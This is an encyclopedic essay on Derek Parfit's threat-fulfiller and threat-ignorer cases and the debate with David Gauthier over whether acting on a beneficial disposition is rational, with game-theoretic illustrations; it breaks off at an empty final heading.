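# Parfit's threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers: can it be rational to have a disposition that leads to disaster?

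## Parfit's question and the island case (1984)

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two men on a desert island. One owns a bomb that could blow up the island, and he always carries out his threats. The other, who has been his slave, has made himself into someone who always ignores threats. One day the owner forgets this and threatens to explode the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, and the owner sets off the bomb, killing them both.

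Parfit held that the second man was rational to make himself a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore the threat. This is a claim about practical rationality, or what people have most reason to do, and Parfit made it while arguing about morality. Some philosophers, especially David Gauthier, had hoped to show that it is rational even for a purely self-interested person to keep a promise when doing so is worse for him, because he would benefit from becoming someone who keeps promises. The island case is a counterexample to the inference that if a person benefits from having a disposition, it is rational for him to act on it.

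### The Self-interest Theory

Parfit calls the background theory the Self-interest Theory, or S. According to S, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him. S leaves open whether what makes a life go well is happiness, the fulfilment of desires or a list of good things such as knowledge. It implies that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and that it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for himself. When there is risk, the rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit: the possible gains minus the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a nine-in-ten chance of gaining some benefit B, with a one-in-ten chance of losing something worth twice as much, has an expected benefit of 9/10 B − 2/10 B, or 7/10 B.

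Parfit did not accept S. In *Introduction to the Collection*, which opens a volume of essays on the book, Sauchelli describes the attempt to show that S is false as one of the book's recurring threads. But Parfit wanted to reject S for good reasons, and he spends much of Part One arguing against bad ones. One group of the bad reasons depends on the difference between acts and dispositions.

A person is never self-denying if he is disposed never to do what he believes will be worse for himself. He need not be selfish, since the happiness of people he loves may be a large part of his own. By the standard of S this is the supremely rational disposition, yet it can be bad for the person who has it. Parfit's example is a driver whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other car and promises the stranger a large reward for taking him home, where his money is. But the driver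 is transparent, meaning he cannot deceive others about his intentions and dispositions, because a blush or a tone of voice always gives him away. He is also never self-denying. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The stranger can see this and drives on. The driver would have got home if he had been trustworthy, reliably disposed to keep his promises even when doing so would be worse for him.

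Parfit argues that the driver cannot simply decide in the desert to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. As long as the driver remains never self-denying, he knows that he will not pay once he is home.

Parfit does not think that S therefore fails by its own standard. The only aim S sets is that one's life go well, and having the supremely rational disposition is part of that aim only if it makes one's life go better. If trustworthiness would be better for the driver, S implies that it would be irrational for him not to make himself trustworthy if he can. The result is still odd, because a person who follows S may have to turn himself into someone who sometimes acts in ways that are irrational according to S.

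### Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery

To show that the oddity is harmless, Parfit tells a story he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A man breaks into the narrator's house and hears him calling the police, who need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber orders the narrator to open the safe where he hoards his gold. He threatens to start shooting the narrator's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes.

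Handing over the gold would be irrational, because the robber would then have a motive to kill the whole family before he leaves, so that they can't describe his car to the police. Ignoring the threat would also be irrational, since he may well kill one child to prove that he means it. But the narrator has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short while, and he drinks it before the robber can stop him. He reels about the room, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the narrator begs him to go on. Threats no longer influence the narrator, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since he is in no state to write down the car's number. The narrator might hurt someone before the police come, but he has no gun, and this danger is small compared with the one he has escaped.

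The title refers to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the narrator remembers reading. Schelling (1980) lists drugging one's brain and breaking the hand one uses to sign cheques among the ways to evade extortion, and remarks that it may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". Schelling was interested in how such tactics work, while Parfit wanted to know how to judge what the man does once the drug has taken effect.

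Parfit argues that, on any plausible theory, it is rational for the man to take the drug, and what he does afterwards is very irrational. An acceptable theory can therefore imply that it is rational to cause oneself to act irrationally, so this implication is no objection to S. Parfit calls it rational irrationality when someone acts irrationally from a disposition or belief that it was rational to acquire or keep. The story also counts against the book's principle (G1), which says that acting from a motive cannot be irrational if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it. It would be irrational for the man to sober up while the robber is in the house, but his drugged acts are still irrational.

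In Parfit's original story, the narrator's ravings convince the robber that threats are useless, and it is hard to call an act irrational when it saves one's children. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) removes this problem by supposing that the robber sees the narrator take the drug and already knows what it does. The narrator then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but these acts only do harm, since being in the drugged state is already enough to protect him. The amended case seems to rely only on what almost anyone would say about it, as a counterexample should.

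### A useful belief about promises

Parfit wanted to defeat an argument about a common kind of agreement. Each member of a group does better if all keep their promises than if none do, but each does worse by keeping his own, whatever the others do. People will exclude from such agreements anyone they know to be never self-denying, so it seems that a self-interested person would do well to become trustworthy. Parfit points out that such a person would do better still to look trustworthy and break his word whenever he could do so secretly. To give the argument its best chance, Parfit rules this out by assuming that everyone is transparent, perhaps because someone has invented a cheap and accurate lie detector.

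Parfit also grants that people cannot become trustworthy while they think it irrational to keep a promise when doing so would be worse for them. They would then have to change their beliefs about rationality. People find it hard to change a belief merely because the change would benefit them, so they might hire hypnotists, who would also have to make them forget the whole transaction. On these assumptions, S implies that it is rational to acquire the belief Parfit calls B, which is that it is rational to keep one's promises even when one knows that this will be worse for oneself. Some people conclude from this that B is true. If they were right, they would have solved what the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the profoundest problem of Ethics", because they would have started from self-interest and arrived at moral reasons that outweigh it.

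Parfit's first objection, which he owed to Shelly Kagan, is a dilemma. B contradicts S, since S implies that keeping such promises is irrational. So if S is true, B is false, and if S is false, it cannot support B. The same holds if we speak of the best theory of rationality instead of the true one. Parfit compares this to a man who learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to make him believe that he is healthy. The man may have an excellent reason to acquire the belief, but that reason has no bearing on whether he is ill.

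This argument looks decisive, but it did not convince some people Parfit knew. They agreed that a false theory cannot directly support B, but still felt that B gained some support from the fact that self-interest recommends believing it. To answer them, Parfit turned from promises to threats, where he found another belief about rationality that self-interest recommends in the same way but that is plainly mistaken.

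### Threats and the people who ignore them

Suppose one person says he will do X unless another does Y. Parfit calls this a warning if doing X would be worse for the other person but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. Schelling had drawn much the same distinction. A landowner who says he will call the police on a trespasser is saying he will do what he would have every incentive to do. If he says he will shoot, he has to convince the trespasser that he would do something he would much rather avoid.

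Transparent people cannot bluff, so among them only a threat-fulfiller can make threats that work. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, even when he knows that this will be worse for him. In Parfit's stories he is otherwise never self-denying, so he makes a threat only when he expects to gain by it. If everyone around him is never self-denying, they will believe him and give way, because defiance would be worse for them. He might use this power only to deter aggressors, or he might demand the largest share of whatever people produce together, or force others into slavery by threatening mutual destruction.

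The remedy is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when he knows that this will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller who can see this disposition will leave him alone, since the threat would fail and the threat-fulfiller would then carry it out, making things worse for himself. Schelling had already written that obstinacy may deter the threat, but that both sides lose if the other party is not persuaded and commits himself anyway. An appendix to Parfit's book works out what happens when such dispositions spread through a whole population, though the argument about belief requires only two people.

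### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit tells the story in two parts. In My Slavery, the narrator and one other person live on the island. Both are transparent, and at first both are never self-denying. The other person, who has the bomb, then makes himself a threat-fulfiller. By regularly threatening to explode it, he forces the narrator to toil for him. His only limit is that he must leave the narrator's life worth living, because otherwise giving in would no longer be better for the narrator than death. Killing him would not help, because the bomb explodes automatically unless he regularly dials a secret number.

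The narrator can end his slavery by transparently becoming a threat-ignorer. The owner foolishly failed to announce in advance that he would disregard any such change. He might still make a new threat, but this would so clearly be worse for him that the risk is small. Let G be what the narrator gains by freedom and L what he loses if the bomb explodes, both relative to his life as a slave, and let p be the probability of the explosion. By the rule of expected benefit, he should make the change if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. Parfit gives no figures, but on his description p is small and G is very large, while L cannot be huge, since the narrator would lose only a wretched life. S therefore implies that he should become a threat-ignorer. If he cannot do so without believing that it is always rational to ignore threats, S implies that he should acquire this belief too.

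By the start of How I End My Slavery, the narrator has done both. Then the two men have bad luck. The owner forgets for a moment what the narrator has become. He wants the coconut the narrator has just picked, and he makes his standard threat to blow them both to pieces unless the narrator hands it over. The narrator knows that the owner reliably fulfils his threats and that refusing will certainly be worse for himself. But he now believes that ignoring threats is rational even then. He acts on this belief and refuses, and the owner blows them both up.

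Parfit separately judges how the man acquired his disposition, the man himself, and his refusal. Acquiring the disposition and the belief was rational, because the gamble was a good one even though he lost. Since he acts on a belief that it was rational for him to acquire, Parfit says we might concede that he is not irrational. But his refusal is irrational, because he knows it is disastrous for him and better for no one, and having acquired the belief rationally does not make the refusal any more rational.

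If so, the case refutes the principle that Parfit labels (G2): if it is rational to make yourself believe that an act is rational, then the act is rational. The argument about promises seems to rest on (G2), and anyone who relies on the principle there has to accept what it implies about the coconut. Parfit does not conclude that keeping promises to your own disadvantage is irrational. There may be other grounds for thinking it rational, but the usefulness of the belief is not one of them. A defender of B also can't argue that a belief gains support when a false theory recommends it, because one could invent a false theory that recommended believing the Moon to be blue.

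An endnote in the book considers a better defence, that the principle may hold only for beliefs that are still worth having when one acts. The narrator's belief was useful to him until the owner spoke, but then became a liability that, according to S, he should have dropped, so the coconut would not be a counterexample. Parfit replies that this defence undermines the argument that it is rational to keep promises. Believing B is useful while others are deciding whether to admit one to an agreement, but when the time comes to keep a promise that it would be better for one to break, S implies that one should drop B as well. Much of Parfit's later dispute with Gauthier concerns this point about timing.

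### What the case needs

Parfit's argument depends entirely on the claim that it is irrational to die for a coconut. He does not derive this claim from anything more basic. He expects readers to agree with it, and Gauthier for some years did not. Richard Yetter Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, does agree, and explains that the benefits of a disposition may come from merely having it, while the acts it leads to are entirely bad. In Chappell's example, a demon will torture everyone forever unless you take a pill that makes you want others to suffer. You should take the pill, but you should not then hurt anybody.

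Chappell is less happy with Parfit's leniency towards the person. Parfit had said that a mother is blameless when she acts wrongly out of love for her child, a love it would be wrong for her to lose. Chappell objects that someone who hurts people out of the malice induced by the pill still merits disapproval, even if his malice is fortunate for the world. The objection concerns moral blame, and it applies to the man on the island only by analogy. It does suggest that the concession about the person is the weakest of Parfit's judgements, though the case against (G2) would still hold without that concession.

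Several stipulations matter more. The narrator must be transparent, because otherwise he could pretend to ignore threats while remaining ready to give up the coconut. Parfit included the change of belief to help his opponents. As he later explained, a man who ignored the threat while thinking it irrational to do so would be acting against his own judgement, which might seem enough to make his act irrational. The man must also lose a good deal by refusing. Parfit conceded that death would hardly be a loss if the alternative were a return to slavery, so in the later version a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and a man who gives up the coconut will soon be free.

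It must also make sense to say that the man should have handed over a coconut, though he was disposed to refuse. Parfit holds that a person could have acted otherwise, in the sense that matters for what he ought to do, unless the act would have been impossible whatever his desires and dispositions had been. Only his disposition kept this man from handing one over.

The stipulation most open to challenge is that the disposition admits no exceptions. An exception for cases where ignoring a threat would be disastrous would cover the owner's standard threat, which is to blow up the island. The owner would see this, and the narrator would be a slave again. Parfit adopts Gauthier's remark that any qualification might have made the disposition less valuable in advance, and simply assumes that only the unqualified disposition would have been as good. He also rejects the exception because anyone who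 allows it for threats must allow a similar one for promises, and a disposition to keep one's word except when this is too burdensome would undermine the argument for trustworthiness that the case is meant to test.

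## What happens when many people become threat-fulfillers or threat-ignorers

The island has only two inhabitants, but in Appendix A of *Reasons and Persons*, "A World Without Deception", Parfit asks how the same dispositions would work in a whole society. He starts from the Status Quo, in which everyone is transparent and never self-denying. Someone then becomes trustworthy, a threat-fulfiller, a threat-ignorer, or some combination of these, but otherwise remains never self-denying.

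Parfit first says that each person would probably do better to become trustworthy, a threat-fulfiller, and a threat-ignorer. By the end of the appendix he recommends only being trustworthy and ignoring threats, because the value of fulfilling threats depends so heavily on whether other people have become threat-fulfillers or threat-ignorers.

### How the gains depend on other people

A diagram in the appendix plots how much a person gains from each disposition against how many other people have the disposition that affects that gain. The gain from being trustworthy depends on how many others are trustworthy. If nobody else is, a trustworthy person gains little, because the agreements that would benefit him need partners who will also keep their word. He gains most when everybody is trustworthy.

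A threat-fulfiller gains most when there are no threat-ignorers, since everyone he threatens will then give way, and he gains less as the number of threat-ignorers grows. A threat-ignorer gains nothing if nobody else is a threat-fulfiller, and gains most if everybody else is. Parfit is speaking here of someone who is merely a threat-ignorer. He adds "merely" because someone who threatens to ignore other people's threats fulfils his own threat by ignoring them. A mere threat-ignorer fulfils no other threats.

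Trustworthy people and threat-fulfillers can both end up better off than in the Status Quo, but a mere threat-ignorer can only avoid ending up worse off. Threat-fulfillers leave him alone, so he keeps what he would have had in a world without threats. His gain may still be very large, as it was for the slave on the island, because the alternative was to be far worse off than in the Status Quo.

Trustworthy people gain from agreements that create new benefits, as in some co-operative forms of farming or industry, and nobody else has to lose. A threat-fulfiller, however, always gains at someone else's expense. Even if he makes threats only to protect himself, he leaves the aggressor worse off than if the aggression had succeeded.

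The diagram leaves out the risks, which Parfit thinks are small as long as everyone is transparent. A threat-fulfiller will threaten a known threat-ignorer only through a lapse like the one over the coconut. The risk for a trustworthy person is that a partner who means to do his share will turn out to be unable to do it.

### Better for each person, worse for everyone

Suppose one person in a large society makes himself a threat-fulfilling threat-ignorer while everyone else remains never self-denying. Ignoring threats doesn't benefit him yet, because nobody else can make a credible one. But his own threats all succeed, and he rises as far above the Status Quo as he ever will. As others make the same changes, his threats work on fewer people, and his readiness to ignore threats starts to protect him. Once everyone has changed, he is back at the Status Quo, or a little below it because someone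 may still make a threat by mistake.

A threat-fulfiller who changed back completely, becoming never self-denying again, would be at the mercy of all the other threat-fulfillers in his society. Parfit supposes that most would be too good-natured to exploit him, but a few would. The person might still do well to stop being a threat-fulfiller, because his threats no longer work on anyone and he might foolishly make one. This is why Parfit's final recommendation is only to become a trustworthy threat-ignorer.

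Parfit can therefore say that each person would be better off becoming a threat-fulfilling threat-ignorer, whatever others do, but that everyone would be worse off if all did this than if none did. Each person benefits from his own change but is harmed by other people's changes, and the harm may be greater than the benefit.

Parfit allows one exception. If anyone who changed in this way would cause everyone else to do the same, nobody would benefit from changing, since each person would be choosing between a world in which nobody has changed and one in which everybody has. Parfit thinks this is unlikely in a large society. It is more likely between two people who watch each other closely. His exception covers only causal influence, while later decision theories also address people who choose alike merely because they reason alike.

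### An illustration with two people

These figures are illustrative and do not come from Parfit. Two people each have one of three dispositions. If a threat-fulfiller threatens someone who does not ignore threats, the victim gives him 10 units. There is a 0.5% chance that he will mistakenly threaten an ignorer. If he does, he carries out the threat and each of them loses 100 units. Each person's expected loss from such mistakes is 0.5 units, or 1 unit if both are fulfillers and either may make the mistake. The table gives the expected payoff to the person whose disposition is on the left.

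| Own disposition | Other is never self-denying | Other is an ignorer | Other is a fulfilling ignorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never self-denying | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Ignorer | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fulfilling ignorer | 10 | −0.5 | −1 |

If two people can only stay never self-denying or become fulfilling ignorers, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by becoming a fulfilling ignorer whatever the other does, getting 10 instead of 0 if the other has not changed, and −1 instead of −10 if he has. So both change and get −1, though both would have got 0 if neither had changed. If each knew that the other would copy him, he would be choosing between 0 and −1 and would stay as he was, as in Parfit's exception.

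The dilemma depends on mistakes being rare. If the chance of a mistaken threat were above 5%, two fulfilling ignorers would lose more than 10 units each, and someone facing a fulfilling ignorer would do better to submit than to be one too. The game would then be a game of chicken, in which each player wants to be the only one who refuses to back down.

The result changes if they can also become mere ignorers. The best reply to a never self-denying person is still to become a fulfilling ignorer, but the best reply to a fulfilling ignorer is now to become a mere ignorer, who loses 0.5 instead of 1. A fulfiller gains nothing against an ignorer and risks a mistake. If each person must settle on one disposition rather than choose at random, the only stable pair is two mere ignorers, since in every other pair at least one person would gain by changing. On these figures, Parfit's "whatever others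 do" also seems slightly too strong, because a fulfilling ignorer does half a unit worse against a mere ignorer than someone who never changed.

Two ignorers are only weakly stable, however. Either could go back to being never self-denying and lose nothing, because there are no threats to ignore until a fulfiller appears. In a large population whose members meet at random, people might gradually do the same. On these figures, once more than one person in 21 has gone back, a newcomer who fulfils threats will gain more by threatening these people than he loses by mistakenly threatening the remaining ignorers.

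An ignorer also relies on fulfillers rarely making mistakes. Against a fulfilling ignorer, someone who submits loses 10, while someone who ignores threats loses, on average, 100 times the chance of a mistake. Submitting is therefore better once that chance passes 10%. The test for the slave on the island, whether (1 − p)G is greater than pL, gives the same threshold if p is the chance of a mistake, G is the 10 saved by not submitting, and L is the 90 by which a fulfilled threat is worse than submitting.

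In this example, people benefit from making threats only while there are others who would submit to them. Similarly, Gauthier (1994) wrote in *Assure and Threaten* that the rational response to someone who would make threats may be a policy of resisting them, and that "in a world of fully rational persons threats might prove altogether irrational". He did not try to prove this.

### Morality, the weak and the strong

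Trustworthy people, threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers all depart from being never self-denying, but people think that morality requires only trustworthiness. Parfit uses the comparison to explain why. Everyone would be better off if all were trustworthy than if no one were. Everyone would not gain in this way if all became threat-fulfilling threat-ignorers, so it is not plausible that people who are all never self-denying about threats have a duty to change.

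Parfit says that if some people have bad enough intentions, perhaps we ought to become transparent threat-fulfillers to deter them. He thinks it is morally better for people who can deceive others only to pretend to be threat-fulfillers, and he regards nuclear deterrence as the clearest case. He says that if people with bad intentions have already become threat-fulfillers, we could claim that we have a duty to become transparent threat-ignorers.

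But threat-ignorers also ignore defensive threats, as in an example of Gauthier's. Two farmers have shared the upkeep of a lane. The first plans to stop, knowing that the second needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The second threatens to let the lane go to ruin, which would be worse for both. If the first farmer is a transparent threat-ignorer, this threat is useless and he gets his free ride. He would also have had it in the Status Quo, where the threat would not have been credible. A threat-ignorer keeps what he would have had in the Status Quo, which may include an unfair advantage.

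Parfit also argues that if everyone is never self-denying, the strong can exploit the weak with warnings, because the strong may lose nothing by harming people who refuse to make concessions. But if the weak had weapons that could destroy both sides, they might protect themselves by becoming transparent threat-fulfillers. He suggests that this may be partly why General Pierre Gallois, who campaigned for a French nuclear deterrent, welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. In a book on nuclear strategy, Gallois argued that two nations with nuclear weapons, even unequally armed ones, are bound to the existing order between them. Kirkus Reviews found some truth in this but thought much of what he said was untenable.

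Parfit thought that any such protection for the weak would be insecure, since they would lose it if the strong became transparent threat-ignorers. If everyone became a threat-fulfilling threat-ignorer, everyone would face a greater risk of disaster, so the changes might be worse for all, including the weak.

### When people are partly opaque

In the actual world, people can partly hide their dispositions, so a real threat-fulfiller or threat-ignorer has difficulty proving what he is. He could carry out or ignore a few threats when doing so would harm him only slightly. But a never self-denying person would have reason to do the same, because it is useful to appear unmoved by threats. Other people know this, so they will still doubt that the threat-fulfiller or threat-ignorer would act the same way if it would harm him greatly. Parfit concludes that a threat-fulfiller should welcome infallible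 lie detectors.

Parfit notes that pretence would be as useful with threats as it is with promises. Gauthier had replied to the point about promises that people are too translucent for this, because they would sometimes fail to hide their intentions. Parfit accepted this reply for the sake of argument, but it leaves open how useful a disposition is when others can see it only imperfectly.

In economics, Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that the advantage of being the first to commit disappears if the other player's view of the commitment is even slightly unreliable. The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose others are certain that a man has made himself a threat-fulfiller. If they see some sign that he has not, they will assume they have misread him and give way to his threats anyway. He would then have no reason to acquire the disposition, which could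 only harm him. But others can work this out too, so they should not have been certain that he had it.

Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, applied the idea to a monopolist who faces one possible competitor in each of a series of markets. If a competitor enters and the monopolist fights, both make a loss. If the monopolist accommodates the competitor, the competitor makes a profit and the monopolist breaks even. Declaring that he will fight is therefore a threat in Parfit's sense. In an earlier model by Kreps and Wilson, a small chance that the monopolist is predisposed to fight is enough to keep competitors out until the last few markets. Adolph and Wolfstetter instead assumed that a monopolist who can commit himself to fighting chooses whether to do so, and that competitors may misperceive his choice. In their model, competitors enter every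 market and the monopolist never fights.

These results assume that players do not choose their commitments at random. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomise, and that when the noise is small its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* varied how reliably the second player could see the first player's move, and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that commitment also loses its value in many standard games if the other player must pay even a small cost to observe it, but regains it if the players are not fully rational.

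Bagwell's argument is also weaker when applied to someone who never chose his disposition. If a man's temperament or upbringing made him a threat-fulfiller, others cannot reason that he would not have bothered to become one. The monopolist in Kreps and Wilson's model may have been born a threat-fulfiller, and a small chance that he was one was enough to deter most competitors.

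## Gauthier's defence of acting on the disposition, and Parfit's answer (1984 to 2001)

Gauthier at first accepted the conclusion that Parfit thought absurd. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to derive morality from self-interest, he wrote of the island case, "We are unmoved." He held that if a disposition is the best one for a person to have, acting on it is rational, even when the person knows that the act will be worse for him.

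This view revises the standard Self-interest Theory, S, on which a person should perform the acts with the greatest expected benefit. On Gauthier's version, a person should have the dispositions with the greatest expected benefit, and acts that result from those dispositions are rational.

Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls the step from a rational disposition to a rational act the Inheritance Principle, and traces the dispute to two ways of building a theory of rationality. Parfit starts from an aim, that one's life go well, and assesses acts and dispositions separately by that aim, so a good disposition may well produce irrational acts. Gauthier starts from an ideally rational person, and counts an act as rational if it accords with the principles that would govern such a person. Darwall also finds a tension in Gauthier's position. Gauthier counts a disposition as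 rational only because it best satisfies the person's desires. If that aim can determine which dispositions are rational, it is hard to see why it can't also determine which acts are.

### Three versions of the view

A disposition can be good for someone at one time and bad for him at another, so Gauthier has to say when it must be good. In *Bombs and Coconuts*, Parfit distinguishes three answers. According to (A), it is rational for someone to act on a disposition if he acquired it because he reasonably believed that having it would make his life go better. The man on the island reasonably believed this, so (A) implies that he is rational to refuse and die.

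Gauthier later gave up (A) in an essay for *Reading Parfit* (1997). He now held that people need not stick to a disposition if they know it has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit states this as (B): it is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. The man can then hand over the coconut, because after the owner's threat the man no longer has reason to believe that becoming a threat-ignorer made his life go better.

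Parfit replied by changing the man's history. Suppose he would have died years ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed an order that proved fatal. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better by giving him extra years, so (B) implies that he should refuse and be killed. Parfit grants that sticking to a disposition has some appeal in the case of promises, since someone who has gained from being trustworthy may think it rational to keep his word even when this becomes a burden. But Parfit sees no reason why a man should die as a threat-ignorer merely because ignoring threats once saved his life.

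The case becomes worse for Gauthier once a rescue party has landed and the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. It would now be rational for him to try to stop being a threat-ignorer. Parfit argues that Gauthier must agree, because it is useful to be disposed to lose one's dispositions whenever they become disastrous, and Gauthier holds that it is rational to act on a useful disposition. If it is irrational for the man to remain a threat-ignorer, there seems no reason to insist that he is rational when he acts as one. Parfit allows that an act can be rational even if it comes from a disposition one should have lost. A man who should have become trustworthy, but remained never self-denying, may still act rationally when he does what is best for himself. But that act is good for him, whereas the only reason for refusing to give up the coconut is that the refusal comes from the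 disposition.

Parfit therefore offers Gauthier (C), the claim that it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is now making one's life go better. This deals with every version of the island case, since the disposition is disastrous by the time the man has to act on it. Gauthier also seemed to rely on something like (C) when he said, of the armed robbery, that temporary insanity was the rational disposition for the father to have and that the father's drugged acts were rational too. Gauthier can't have been comparing lifelong dispositions, because it would be better to hand over the gold than to be insane for life.

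The drugged man is still a problem for (C). In the amended case, which Parfit devised to meet an objection from Gauthier, the robber is already convinced, and the man's crazy acts only do harm. But being drugged still protects the family, so (C) implies that these acts are rational as long as they do no more harm than the drug prevents. Parfit points out that even Hume required a rational person to be trying to achieve his aims, and this man is trying to frustrate his own. Gauthier answered that "rationality" was a technical term in both men's work, so intuitions about the case mattered little. Parfit replied that he had used the word in its ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's view would be trivial if it were true only by stipulation.

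Gauthier could have given a better reply by agreeing that the drugged man's acts are irrational. As Darwall had pointed out, the Inheritance Principle concerns dispositions to follow some principle of choice, and the drugged man follows none. But this reply would not have helped with the coconut case, because the man on the island does follow a principle, which is never to give in to threats.

The most serious problem with (C) for Gauthier is that he loses his argument about promises, because of the point about timing that Parfit had made in his book. The argument may still apply if a person has to keep one agreement while he is negotiating another. But if he can break a promise quickly and in secret, it would be best for him to stop being trustworthy just long enough to do so, and (C) implies that this would be rational. Gauthier could reply that nobody can count on keeping such things secret,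 but, as Parfit says, this is only the ancient claim that honesty is the best policy.

The table shows whether each version implies that the act is rational.

| Act | (A) | (B) | (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the coconut in the original case | Yes | No | No |
| Refusing it when the disposition once saved one's life and rescuers have landed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful acts under the drug, when the robber is already convinced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
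| Keeping a promise one could secretly break, after gaining from being trustworthy | Yes | Yes | No |

Gauthier needs a version of his view on which acting on the disposition is rational in the promise case but not in the coconut case. Only (B), applied to the original coconut case, gives both results, and it stops doing so once the disposition has a good enough record.

### Useful beliefs and the demon

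Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his view of rationality. He at first took S as a premise, which exposed him to Kagan's objection that S can't support a theory that contradicts it. He later dropped that premise and argued directly for his own view.

Parfit doubts that people would do better by accepting Gauthier's view. On S, people should also acquire useful dispositions if they can, but acting on those dispositions need not be rational. They would lose by accepting S only if believing S made the dispositions harder to acquire. If it did, people would have a practical reason to believe Gauthier's view, but this would not be evidence that the view is true. To show that it is true, Gauthier would need what Parfit calls (D), the principle that a belief about which acts are rational must be true if we benefit from holding it.

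Gauthier himself rejected (D). He imagined a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality, and said that it would then be "rational to hold false beliefs about rationality". Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that people act rationally only if they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie. This belief would be useful, but nobody would think it true. If one belief about rationality benefited some people while a contradictory belief benefited others, (D) would imply that both were true. Parfit concludes that without (D), Gauthier can claim only that it is useful to believe that acting morally is rational, and the belief may be an illusion.

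Gauthier also complained that S can make it a curse to be rational. He admitted that on his own view it could be a curse to reason well about facts, if someone rewarded bad reasoning, but he thought no theory could avoid this. Parfit replied that a theory could easily avoid it by defining good reasoning as whatever reasoning benefits us. This would not make the theory any better, he argued, so it is no objection to S that irrational people are sometimes rewarded.

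### Lewis on retaliation

Gauthier had defended a similar inference in 1984, in a debate about nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and that retaliation would merely add to the deaths. Gauthier argued that if forming this intention is rational, then acting on it is also rational if deterrence fails. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed that forming the intention could be right, but thought retaliating would still be wrong.

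Gauthier thought this inconsistent. To call an action irrational is to say that one should not perform it, and someone who accepts a policy can't say this about the actions the policy requires. Lewis accepted Gauthier's account of "irrational" but denied the inconsistency, because he was judging two different actions, one performed today and the other tomorrow. He likewise held that people who stand ready to retaliate have done right but would do wrong if they retaliated, and he saw no need for a single verdict on them.

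Parfit adds that the policy does not require the acts. The intention deters the enemy, and if it works nobody retaliates. People who become trustworthy or take the drug must expect to act in ways that are bad for them, but these acts are only side effects. If a policy that was good for them needed these acts to succeed, the acts would not be bad for them. So we can think that the best situation is one in which someone will act in a certain way, and still think it irrational to act in this way.

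Lewis noted a point in Gauthier's favour. To form an intention, one must do more than say "I shall". One must give oneself a motive for carrying it out, presumably a desire, and retaliation would then satisfy that desire. Lewis answered that if the desire did not fit with the rest of what one wanted, it would make retaliation rational only in a minimal sense.

Gauthier also argued that people could not form the intention to retaliate if they believed that retaliating would be irrational. Parfit answered that they could use drugs or hypnosis, and that they might need these just as much to make themselves believe that a pointless and suicidal act was rational. Neither reply explains how a clear-headed person could commit himself simply by deciding to, and Gauthier's next argument centred on this.

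### Judging ways of deliberating

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first farmer needs help now and could return it next week, but he is about to retire to Florida and would gain nothing by returning it. He knows that if he always does what will be best for him from then on, he won't help. He therefore can't sincerely assure his neighbour that he will, and since he is a poor liar, both men harvest alone.

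An objector, who Gauthier says might be Parfit, suggests that the farmer should make himself believe, falsely, that it is rational to return help. Gauthier thinks the objector is wrong to treat acts like beliefs. Whether a belief is true does not depend on how anyone reasons, so a false belief can be useful. The objector assumes that acts have a similarly independent standard, namely whether they are best for the agent from the time of acting onwards. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this standard. If a person's aim is that his life go well, his way of deliberating should be judged by all its effects on his life, including the acts it makes possible as well as those it selects. A farmer who deliberates in a way that lets him give sincere assurances gets his harvest in. Gauthier concludes that this way of deliberating is rational, and so are the acts it supports.

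This is his strongest reply, because it does not rely on (D). He now offers an account of what makes acts rational, rather than arguing that a belief must be true because it is useful. On this account, there is no further truth for the useful belief to be wrong about. But the demon is still awkward for him, because if it rewarded people for deciding everything by the colour of their ties, this way of deliberating would have the best effects, and Gauthier would seem committed to calling it rational.

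Gauthier did not think it rational to honour every commitment. Someone who has foolishly promised to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise if this would only slightly inconvenience the friend. But someone who has offered $100 for a thing he could have had for $50 should pay, provided it is worth $100 to him, since he still does better than if he had made no offer. Gauthier therefore proposed that a person should keep a commitment if his life will then go at least as well as it would have gone if he had never made one. Otherwise he should do whatever is best from now on.

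Gauthier applies this test to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if he believes at that time that you intend to drink a toxin in the morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and whether you get the money will be settled before you have to drink it. Gauthier thinks that you should drink it, because you will still be better off than if you had never formed the intention. If nothing else would convince the scholar, most people would agree to spend the night tied to a couch with a tube in their mouths that would release the toxin at eight. He thinks it would be odd if agreeing to this were rational but deciding to drink the toxin, which is less unpleasant, were not.

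### Failed threats

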